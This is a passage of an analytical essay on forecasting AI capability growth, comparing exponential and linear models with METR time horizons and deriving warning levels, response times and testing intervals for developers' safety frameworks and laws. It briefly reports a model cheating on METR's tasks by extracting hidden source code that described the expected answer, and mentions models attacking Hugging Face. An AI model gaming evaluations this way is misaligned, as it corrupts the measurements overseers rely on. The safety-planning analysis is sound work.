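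The IEA repeated the same error in edition after edition. Its main scenario had the world adding roughly as much solar capacity each year as it was already adding, which is linear growth, while the real additions kept rising. The IEA replies that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. But many readers used them as forecasts, and the cause of the growth was already known. As factories made more panels, panels got cheaper, and more people bought them.

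AI experts have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). According to FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An earlier FRI paper had found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

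The miss on LiveCodeBench Pro was smaller than it looks. As a reader of FRI's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. Still, forecasters had expected this level to take five years. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that FRI's panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

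A forecaster can also choose the right kind of curve but greatly underestimate the growth rate. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford to train transformative AI, using exponential trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she came close on spending and chip prices. But algorithmic efficiency grew by 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed, which over five years compounds to 243-fold growth instead of less than fourfold. Her rate came mainly from an old image-recognition task on which researchers had already found the easy improvements, while many remained to be found for the most advanced AI. Cotra had said she was least sure of this estimate.

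### One year of forecasts, scored

These examples are all underestimates, and people may remember them because they are striking. A survey with questions fixed in advance is a fairer test. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of the year from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored them:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
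|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
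| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. In log-odds, the scale on which ability rises steadily, the median forecaster expected about half the actual progress on Cybench and twice the actual progress on SWE-bench Verified. Half of the forecasters expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public. Those who expected this sooner were no more or less accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

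Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. They were already thinking in multiples, so linear thinking does not explain the error. The starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, but tripling the correct total of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025. The median estimate was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people without expert training.

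### Schrittwieser's two predictions for 2026

In September 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, argued in his essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that people were focusing on what AI systems still got wrong and ignoring how fast they were improving, just as people had ignored how fast the coronavirus was spreading in early 2020. *Are We Misreading the AI Exponential?*, a podcast interview with him, summarises the outlook as task lengths doubling every three to four months. The essay predicted that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026, and that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of that year.

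Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast was right if judged by METR's 50% horizon, since Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. A straight line in hours from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have put eight hours in August 2028, two and a half years later. At 80% reliability his forecast was wrong, because the same model's horizon was only a little over one hour. The tasks also don't resemble an ordinary working day. By June the scores themselves were in doubt, because METR (2026) had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

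The second prediction holds on one test and fails on another. Schrittwieser had relied partly on GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and professionals on tasks such as writing a report. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professionals in about 71% of comparisons. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a harder benchmark covering 11 fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. The tasks have an eight-hour limit and may require agents to search thousands of files. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that all the models scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance.

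Experts might fail many of these tasks too, so a score of 12% does not show how far the models are from expert performance. Safety filters also lowered the scores of two of the leading models. But the result makes it hard to claim that any model matched experts across many industries in 2026, except on self-contained tasks.

### AI 2027 and Metaculus

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described AI progress in unusual detail, with coding fully automated in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario was faster than the group's median forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, so actual progress should turn out slower about four times in five.

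The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the measurable ones ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a predicted year of progress took about 18 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the prediction. Such grades can change a lot when an error in the forecast is corrected. The time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the chart the group originally shared, but that chart contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected version.

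The overall figure also depends on how the group weighted its predictions. It averaged them by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75% for the mean and 84% for the median.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90% and used 75% as their central figure. Part of the rise from 65% may come from a change in the questions, since they had dropped the old benchmark predictions from the middle of 2025. One clear miss was that China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

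AI Futures Project moved its own dates later and then earlier over the same period. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Using METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. Other specialists were surprised too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as thezvi notes.

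Being ahead on this one quantity does not mean the whole scenario is on schedule, and the calculation has a wide range because METR's estimate does. Naam compares the scenario with results on OpenAI's real research tasks and finds it far too fast, with the gap widening. Whether *AI 2027* counts as a success or a failure therefore depends on which prediction is being judged.

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" was about two years away in March 2023 and still about two years away in July 2026, when it was August 2028. This shift is weaker evidence of excessive optimism than it seems, because half of all well-judged median dates should pass without the event. The question also requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so a single test that nobody runs can delay the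 date even while AI improves quickly at everything else.

Two other public forecasting records are mixed. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as wrong and four as not yet settled. The wrong prediction, that open models would fade, has little to do with growth rates.

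### The airspeed record after 1965

None of these AI forecasts has yet been tested against a trend that stopped, as the growth of the official airspeed record did. The record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling about every 11 years on average, and nobody has broken it since. If it had kept doubling at that rate, it would now be about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity.

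The air speed record nearly doubled in nine years, from 1,822 km/h in 1956 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, which was slightly faster than its long-run average growth. Over the next 11 years it rose by only 6%. Nothing in the curve would have led a forecaster in 1965 to expect this slowdown, but a forecaster who also looked at what was funding the growth might have noticed that air forces were turning to missiles and satellites, and that heat was making faster aircraft extremely expensive.

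The choice of measure matters too. An American rocket plane, the X-15, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but this did not count towards the speed record because another aircraft had carried the plane into the air. By then, people could travel much faster than the record showed.

### Correcting a forecast without always choosing the faster one

When a quantity has been multiplying, planners should calculate its future values one doubling at a time, because even people who know the doubling time guess far too low when they skip the steps. This would have helped the participants in the experiments and the readers of the IEA's scenarios.

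Past underestimates of growth are not a reason to always believe the faster of two forecasts. Collections of expert errors tend to feature technologies that kept growing, such as solar power, because growth that stopped makes a less interesting story. Calculating compound growth correctly also doesn't prevent errors about the growth rate or how long it will last. Cotra took her growth rate from the wrong task, and a forecaster in 1965 could have done the calculation correctly without realizing that aircraft were about to stop getting faster. Correcting such errors requires evidence about what causes the growth.

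Planners can also keep a record of their own forecasts, writing each as a date and a probability. For quantities that grow exponentially, it is best to measure errors in doublings. The 2025 revenue forecast, for example, was 0.9 doublings too low. An error of that size shifts a predicted date by about six months if the quantity doubles every seven months, and by less than four months if it doubles every four.

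## Calculating when a capability will arrive

A planner who has chosen a measure and a growth curve can calculate an arrival date from the present level of capability, the danger threshold and the rate of growth. Some errors in these numbers matter far more than others.

### The two formulas

Call the present level H₀, the danger threshold H* and the time until arrival T. Under exponential growth with doubling time D, the level reaches the threshold when H₀ · 2^(T/D) = H*. Dividing by H₀ and taking logarithms gives

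T = D · log₂(H*/H₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go, and each of them takes D. On a straight line that rises by b per day, H₀ + bT = H*, so

T = (H* − H₀)/b

The predicted date depends on the ratio of the target level to the current level in an exponential model, and on the difference between them in a linear model. Going from 100 hours to 200 takes as long as going from 1 hour to 2 if growth is exponential, but a hundred times as long if it is linear.

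The example in this section starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 719 minutes. Stronger models have come out since, but METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable. The threshold is a working month of 167 hours (10,020 minutes), which is 13.9 times the starting level, or 3.8 doublings.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used the same one-month threshold for two reasons. Systems that outperform people given a month to work should be able to write large applications or found companies, and new employees take about a month to learn their job and start being useful. METR could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system. Nobody has established a working month as a danger level, and it is only an illustration here.

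### Why the straight line depends on where it starts

The obvious way to set the slope of a line is to connect an earlier model to Opus 4.6. The table shows the results for three earlier models, using both a line and an exponential through each pair of points. The two oldest values predate METR's March 2026 correction, which had less effect on early models.

| Earlier model | Horizon (minutes) | Linear time to 167 hours | Exponential time to 167 hours |
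|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 293 | 4.4 years | 214 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025 | 60 | 13 years | 367 days |
| GPT-4, 14 March 2023 | 3.5 | 38 years | 524 days |

The linear estimates differ by a factor of almost nine, and the exponential ones by a factor of about two and a half. The horizon still has to rise by 9,301 minutes, which is 13 times its total gain by February 2026. A line that starts near zero therefore needs about 13 times as long as the period it was drawn through. For a line starting from GPT-4, that period is 2.9 years, so the wait is 38 years. Starting the line further back, which normally makes an estimate safer, lengthens the wait almost in proportion.

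This happens because the past growth was not linear. If it had been, all three lines would have had about the same slope. The line from Opus 4.5 comes closest to the current pace, but it is based on uncertain horizons for two models released only 73 days apart, and it still doesn't reach a working month until June 2030.

### Forecasts of level and forecasts of date

For the exponential, the choice is between doubling times. METR's fits to models since 2024, 2023 and 2019 gave 88.6, 130.8 and 196.5 days.

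| Doubling time (days) | Days to 167 hours | Arrival date | Level after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.6 | 337 | 8 January 2027 | 302 times the start (3,600 hours) |
| 130.8 | 497 | 17 June 2027 | 48 times the start (570 hours) |
| 196.5 | 747 | 22 February 2028 | 13 times the start (157 hours) |

The slowest doubling time is 2.2 times the fastest, so the wait for a given capability is also 2.2 times as long. But the capability levels forecast for two years from now differ by a factor of 23. A forecaster using the fastest doubling time would expect AI to complete projects that take a person almost two working years, while one using the slowest would expect it to complete projects that take a little less than a working month.

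The time until a capability arrives is proportional to the doubling time, whereas the capability level depends on the doubling time through an exponent. If the true doubling time is 10% longer than 130.8 days, the wait is also 10% longer, which delays arrival by 50 days. The error in the level compounds, so the level is 30% below the forecast after two years and half the forecast after four.

Forecasts of how capable AI will be on a given date become unreliable faster than forecasts of when it will reach a given capability. It is therefore better for a planner to ask when AI will reach a one-month horizon than what it will be able to do in two years. Some plans still need an answer to the second question, such as a company's design for a safeguard that has to hold until 2028. That answer should be a range of multiples, such as 13 to 302 times the present level, and the safeguard should not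 depend on growth falling near the middle of the range.

Even a single fit leaves some uncertainty about the date. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which puts the one-month horizon between March and October 2027.

### An error of a factor of two

If Opus 4.6's real horizon were twice the measured value, the exponential model's date would move one doubling time earlier, and if the real danger threshold were twice as high, the date would move one doubling time later. The size of the shift is the same whether the threshold is near or far. An error of a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doubling times, which is less than two years even with the paper's original doubling time of 207 days. METR could therefore write in 2025 that its trend pointed to AI doing days or weeks of software work within a decade, even if all its measurements were off by a factor of ten.

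The table shows some actual uncertainties, with a doubling time of 130.8 days.

| Change to the example | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on METR's private tasks only (7 hours 11 minutes) | +0.7 | 97 days later |
| Lower end of METR's range for Opus 4.6 (5 hours) | +1.3 | 165 days later |
| Upper end of that range (66 hours) | −2.5 | 322 days earlier |
| A calendar month of 730 hours as the threshold | +2.1 | 278 days later |
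| A field in which horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter | +5.3 to +6.6 | 1.9 to 2.4 years later |

The last row comes from visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, where METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. Horizons in other fields followed similar exponential trends. A planner worried about a capability outside software can therefore start from METR's growth rate for software, but should not assume the same starting horizon.

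A linear forecast, by contrast, is much more sensitive to the threshold than to the starting level. The line through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reaches the threshold in 4.4 years. With the slope held fixed, doubling the starting level brings that date forward by only four months, while doubling the threshold delays it by 4.7 years. Anyone who expects linear growth should therefore put most of their effort into justifying the threshold.

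The starting level also depends on whether the forecaster starts from the newest model or from the fitted trend. METR's paper put its central estimate for a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Starting from Opus 4.6 with the paper's own doubling time gives April 2028, about 15 months earlier, mainly because Opus 4.6 lies well above the line METR fitted to earlier models. The later date is better if the measurement overstates Opus 4.6's horizon, but if growth has sped up, even April 2028 is too late.

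METR's central estimate had an 80% range of about two years. METR calculated this range by randomly altering its data 10,000 times and recalculating the date each time. The range doesn't account for future changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, to which METR attributed most of its uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian caution that this may not hold beyond METR's 30-hour limit. Only 1.3 of the 3.8 doublings fall within that limit. The wait would grow from 497 days to 821 if each doubling beyond 30 hours took twice as long, and shrink to 335 days if each took half as long.

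### From 50% to 80% reliability

A higher reliability level works like an error in H₀, because it replaces the starting horizon with a shorter one. With METR's logistic formula, the delay between reaching a given task length at 50% and reaching it at a success rate p is

delay = (D/β) · log₂(p/(1 − p))

where β is the slope of the model's success curve. At 80% the logarithm is 2, so the delay is 2D/β. This assumes that later models have the same slope.

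Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. This makes β about 0.6 and puts the two horizons 3.4 doublings apart. If horizons double every 130.8 days, the 80% horizon will reach one working month at the end of August 2028, 14 months after the 50% horizon does.

A few failures on very easy tasks may have widened that gap. When METR removed those failures from the data, the 50% horizon was only about four times the 80% horizon, which would make the delay two doublings, or about nine months.

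Some work needs a success rate much higher than 80%, and METR mentions tasks that are not worth automating below 98%. Under the formula, the 98% date falls about two years after the 50% date if β is 1, and almost three and a half years after it if β is 0.6. Neither figure is very reliable, because METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, and its whole set had 228.

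### When each doubling is faster than the last

The doubling time may itself change. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, one of the documents behind *AI 2027*, included a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D₀ and there are n doublings to go, the waiting times form a geometric series with the sum

T = D₀ · (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

A slowing curve, on which each doubling takes 10% more time, has a similar formula. With a first doubling of 130.8 days, the three cases compare as follows:

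| Each doubling takes | 3.8 doublings (167 hours) | 10 doublings (12,300 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 432 days | 852 days |
| the same time | 497 days | 1,308 days |
| 10% more time | 571 days | 2,085 days |

For a threshold of one working month, the change in pace affects the date less than the choice between METR's three doubling times. For a threshold of about six working years, it moves the date by more than three years. METR cites the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, in which varying the parameter for this change can put the first fully automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. Little data is available to estimate that parameter.

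The shortening curve is hyperbolic, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. As n grows, T approaches 10D₀, so the curve passes every threshold within ten times the first doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.6, that limit falls in September 2029. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal derived the general form of this limit in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). With Lifland and Jurkovic's first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, even if AI starts with a horizon of a nanosecond and needs one of a trillion years.

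The same property can hide a disagreement about the threshold. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a system that matches a company's best engineer at coding for AI research while being much faster and cheaper. Jurkovic thought this required a time horizon of 1.5 months, and Lifland thought it required 10 years, 80 times as long. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the two thresholds are 28 months apart. They are less than 8 months apart on the curve with shortening doubling times, so a forecaster who relies on that curve may barely notice a large error in the threshold.

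titotal accepts that such a curve can be a fair approximation over a short period, but objects that the 10% was arbitrary and that the original model treated it as certain. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. titotal doubts this, because models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) sides with the shortening curve for software tasks whose results are easy to check. A system that keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes could work on a task of any length, so beyond some point each doubling should be easier than the last.

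### One distribution of dates

A planner who can't rule out any of these curves can give each one a weight and combine them. Lifland, for example, gave 45% to constant doubling times, 45% to shortening ones and 10% to lengthening ones, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. Both chose their weights by judgment, informed by what they expected to drive progress.

The combination should also allow for errors in the starting level and threshold. If those errors are normally distributed in doublings, with a standard deviation of one doubling, the chance that the capability has arrived by time t is

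P(t) = Σ wᵢ · Φ(log₂(Hᵢ(t)/H*))

Here wᵢ is the weight on curve i, Hᵢ(t) is the level that curve predicts, and Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ is 50% when a curve's prediction equals the threshold and 84% when the prediction is one doubling above it. A standard deviation of one doubling roughly matches METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6, which is 3.7 doublings wide.

The next table applies the formula to the one-month horizon at 50% reliability, with three sets of weights invented for illustration.

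| | Mixed weights | Fast weights | Slow weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 88.6 days | 25% | 45% | 5% |
| Exponential, 130.8 days | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Exponential, 196.5 days | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Doublings that shorten by 10%, from 130.8 days | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Line through Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| **Chance of arrival by the end of 2026** | 17% | 27% | 7% |
| **By the end of 2027** | 77% | 96% | 49% |
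| **By the end of 2028** | 92% | over 99% | 77% |
| **By the end of 2030** | 96% | over 99% | 87% |
| **Median date** | end of May 2027 | mid-March 2027 | mid-January 2028 |

All three columns use the same measurements, yet their medians differ by up to ten months. The weights matter even more for late dates. By the end of 2030, every curve except the line has almost certainly passed the threshold, while the line has a 44% chance of still being below it. The chance of a later arrival is therefore 44% of the weight given to the line: 4% with the mixed weights and 13% with the slow ones. Measuring Opus 4.6 more precisely would hardly change that. If a planner gives 10% weight to an S-curve that levels off well below the threshold, the total chance of arrival never exceeds about 90%.

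A forecast should combine probabilities rather than average the dates, because one very late date with a weight of 10% can dominate an average. With the mixed weights, the average of the five dates is October 2027, more than four months after the median. Replacing the line with the slower one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the average 11 months later but moves the median by only a few days. A planner who used the average would prepare too late for the curves that hold 90% of the weight.

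The weights should change as time passes. If 2026 ends without a one-month horizon, the weight on the fastest exponential in the mix should fall from 25% to 16%, because that curve implied an almost 50% chance of arrival by then. But a forecaster can make this correction only with tests that can detect a one-month horizon, and METR's tasks of early 2026 are too short.

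## Setting warning levels and response times

If capability grows exponentially, it takes one doubling time to go from half the danger threshold to the threshold, however long the trend has already run. At METR's fitted rates, that is between 3 and 6.5 months. If capability instead grows linearly from near zero, the second half takes about as long as the first, so if the first half took four years, about four more remain.

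### Working back from the danger threshold

Call the response time L and the warning level W. Under exponential growth, capability L days before the threshold is L/D doublings below it:

W = H* · 2^(−L/D)

On a line that rises by b per day, the warning level is L days of growth below the threshold:

W = H* − bL

The table uses a response time of one year and the one-month threshold of 167 hours. The line runs through Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and gains 35.5 hours a year. The last two columns show how much notice the planner would get at METR's fastest and slowest rates.

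| Assumed growth | Warning level (share of threshold) | Warning level (hours) | Notice if the doubling time is 88.6 days | Notice if it is 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 88.6 days | 1/17 | 9.6 | 365 days | 810 days |
| Doubling every 130.8 days | 1/7 | 24 | 247 days | 548 days |
| Doubling every 196.5 days | 1/3.6 | 46 | 165 days | 365 days |
| Straight line | about 4/5 | 131.5 | 31 days | 68 days |

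If a planner relies on a linear model and growth is exponential, they get only one or two months to do a year's work. Assuming exponential growth when growth is linear wastes time, because a warning at 24 hours would come four years before the threshold.

Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, had already passed the lowest of these levels. At the fastest doubling time, a response that takes a year should have begun in January 2026, a month before the model came out.

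The warning level depends on the doubling time just before the threshold, which may differ from today's. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 130.8 days at Opus 4.6, the warning level falls from 24 hours to 17 hours.

### What the response time includes

The response time is a sum:

L = interval between tests + analysis + decision + building the safeguard

A model can cross the warning level the day after a test, so a careful planner allows for the full interval between tests, although the average delay is half that. Suppose a company tests its models every 90 days, takes 30 days to analyse the results and 15 to decide, and then needs 230 days to improve its protection against theft. The total is 365 days, so with a doubling time of 130.8 days, the warning level is 24 hours. Monthly tests would raise the level to 33 hours, and tests every six months would lower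 it to 15 hours.

Some of the work can overlap. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In the example, this would save the 15 days of decision time and perhaps part of the analysis. Building takes much longer than the other steps, so a planner saves the most time by designing the safeguard or ordering equipment in advance.

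Companies can measure some of these times instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for safety drills at least once a year. A drill shows how long a company takes to analyse a result and reach a decision, but not how long it would take to build an untried safeguard.

Detection is slowest when the danger threshold is a change in the rate of progress. One way to cross the automated research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Nobody can detect such a change from a single test result. METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic came out about a year after the speed-up began. For this kind of threshold, planners may have to allow a year for detection before adding time for any other step.

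### Testing intervals in developers' frameworks

In 2023, AI developers began to publish rules for testing dangerous capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, Anthropic published its first policy in September and OpenAI published its first in December. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped to write Anthropic's policy.

These early rules tied tests to the calendar or to effective compute. OpenAI promised to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled, and to send monthly reports to its leadership. Anthropic tested every three months and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a tested model and a dangerous one. In its first framework, published in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning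 progress.

With an estimated growth rate, a multiple of effective compute can be converted into time. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* combines Epoch AI's estimates for training compute and algorithmic progress to estimate that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles every 93 to 102 days, so OpenAI's rule of testing at each doubling also meant a test about every three months. A sixfold buffer equalled eight to nine months of growth.

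A compute rule brings tests forward when growth speeds up, but it can miss gains in capability that come without much extra training, as they did with reasoning models. OpenAI gave such gains as a reason for updating its framework in 2025. It now tests each new frontier model before release, and also tests major AI agents that only its own staff use.

Anthropic found both kinds of rule hard to follow. One round of tests finished three days late, and the company then extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not rush the work (Anthropic, 2026). It also could not confidently predict whether a model was outside the sixfold buffer, so it relied on rough estimates. The longer interval may have produced better tests, but it left less warning time. Horizons grow 2.6-fold in six months if they double every 130.8 days, and more than fourfold if they double every 88.6 days.

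Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The 30 days start at that determination, so a planner also has to count the time it takes to reach it. If the policy calls for outside reviewers, they have another 30 days to comment.

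These deadlines cover analysis and publication, but not building the safeguards. Anthropic publishes its plans for new safeguards in a separate roadmap, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments. An outsider can therefore estimate when Anthropic will report a dangerous capability, but not when the safeguard against it will be ready.

OpenAI's 2025 framework sets scores on automated tests in advance and has no fixed testing interval. Experts may run slower, deeper tests on a model that reaches one of these scores. The company has added more checks since the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

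Google DeepMind's 2025 framework comes closest to the formula for W. It sets an "alert threshold" on its tests to flag that a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round, and provides for more frequent tests if progress speeds up. All three companies wrote their own rules and can change them.

### OpenAI's 208 days from High to Critical

OpenAI's cyber ratings provide a rare measured interval between two danger levels. The 2025 framework rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

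| Date | OpenAI's step | Days after the High rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Plans as though new models could be High | −57 |
| 5 February 2026 | Treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 0 |
| 7 August 2026 | Cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 183 |
| 1 September 2026 | Rates Astra as Critical | 208 |

*OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025), a short Bloomberg report, is the source for the first step, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is the source for the August finding. The 208 days correspond to 2.3 doublings at METR's fastest rate and 1.1 at its slowest. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for cyber tasks, time horizons would have grown 2.7-fold. A planner who needed a year to respond and had waited for the High rating would have been about five months late.

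OpenAI's 2023 framework included an imaginary case much like this one, in which staff forecast that a model will reach Critical cyber capability within six months and the company stops developing it until protections are in place. When the real finding came, the protections were only partly ready. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August, 11 days after the finding, many Astra workloads were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new security standard. OpenAI had also paused one kind of training for two weeks, partly because other models had attacked Hugging Face. The warning had not given OpenAI enough time to prepare, so it gained time through the pauses, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research.

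These dates record when a company made its decisions, and the models may have had the capabilities earlier. A single interval also can't show what is typical. Other planners can still compare it with their own response times, and six to seven months is less time than many safeguards take to put in place.

A warning is also less useful when people disagree about what it requires. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), safety experts claimed in February that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that a High rating required. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. The framework's wording allowed both readings. Settling such questions before a model reaches the warning level makes the decision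 faster.

### Laws and doubling times

Laws usually have longer response times than company safeguards. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, a law on advanced AI, in July 2026, and its audits start in 2028. In those roughly 18 months, time horizons would double about 6 times (64-fold growth) if the doubling time is 88.6 days, or about 2.8 times (sevenfold growth) if it is 196.5 days. The delay gives companies and auditors time to prepare, but rules that fit the models of 2026 may be a poor fit for those of 2028.

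The gap also leaves out the time it took to pass the European Union's AI Act, which was over three years. The Centre for Future Generations expects the Act to be difficult to amend. If a response takes three years and the doubling time is 196.5 days, the warning level for a one-month horizon would be 3.5 hours, about the level of GPT-5 in August 2025. With a doubling time of 88.6 days, it would be under two minutes, which is less than GPT-4 could manage in March 2023 and too weak a signal for any legislature to have acted on.

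Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), makes a similar case about the United States. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. He judges that the first official steps are at least a year behind AI progress, and a year is between two and four doublings at METR's rates.

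He explains that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers were too vague for lawmakers to write good rules, so Anthropic supported laws, including SB 315, that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test results. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules. He proposes that qualified outsiders test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and that the government be able to block a model that fails.

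Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, so he has an interest in public opinion of AI and in its regulation. The rules he proposes would bind his own company, but a developer that already runs such tests could comply more easily than a new rival. His forecast of very powerful AI within a year or two is also disputed. The argument about delay depends on that forecast less than he suggests, because three years is 5.6 doublings even at METR's slowest rate.

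Amodei's proposal can shorten the response to a new capability if lawmakers adopt it before the danger appears. Once a law provides for tests and for blocking a model, responding takes only testing, analysis and a decision, without the years needed to pass a bill. But lawmakers have to grant a strong power in advance, when they know least about how to use it. Amodei himself warns that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work can go into rules that matter little. He says Anthropic has repeatedly had this problem with its own policies, which are far easier to change than a law.

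### Fixed compute thresholds

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a stated amount of compute, because regulators can check that number before anyone tests the model. This threshold stays fixed while the technology changes.

A law might exclude today's models by setting its threshold at ten times the compute of the largest current training run. If training compute keeps growing at its present rate, the leading models will pass that threshold in about a year and a half. After that, the law will cover more models every year, including many that are no longer near the frontier.

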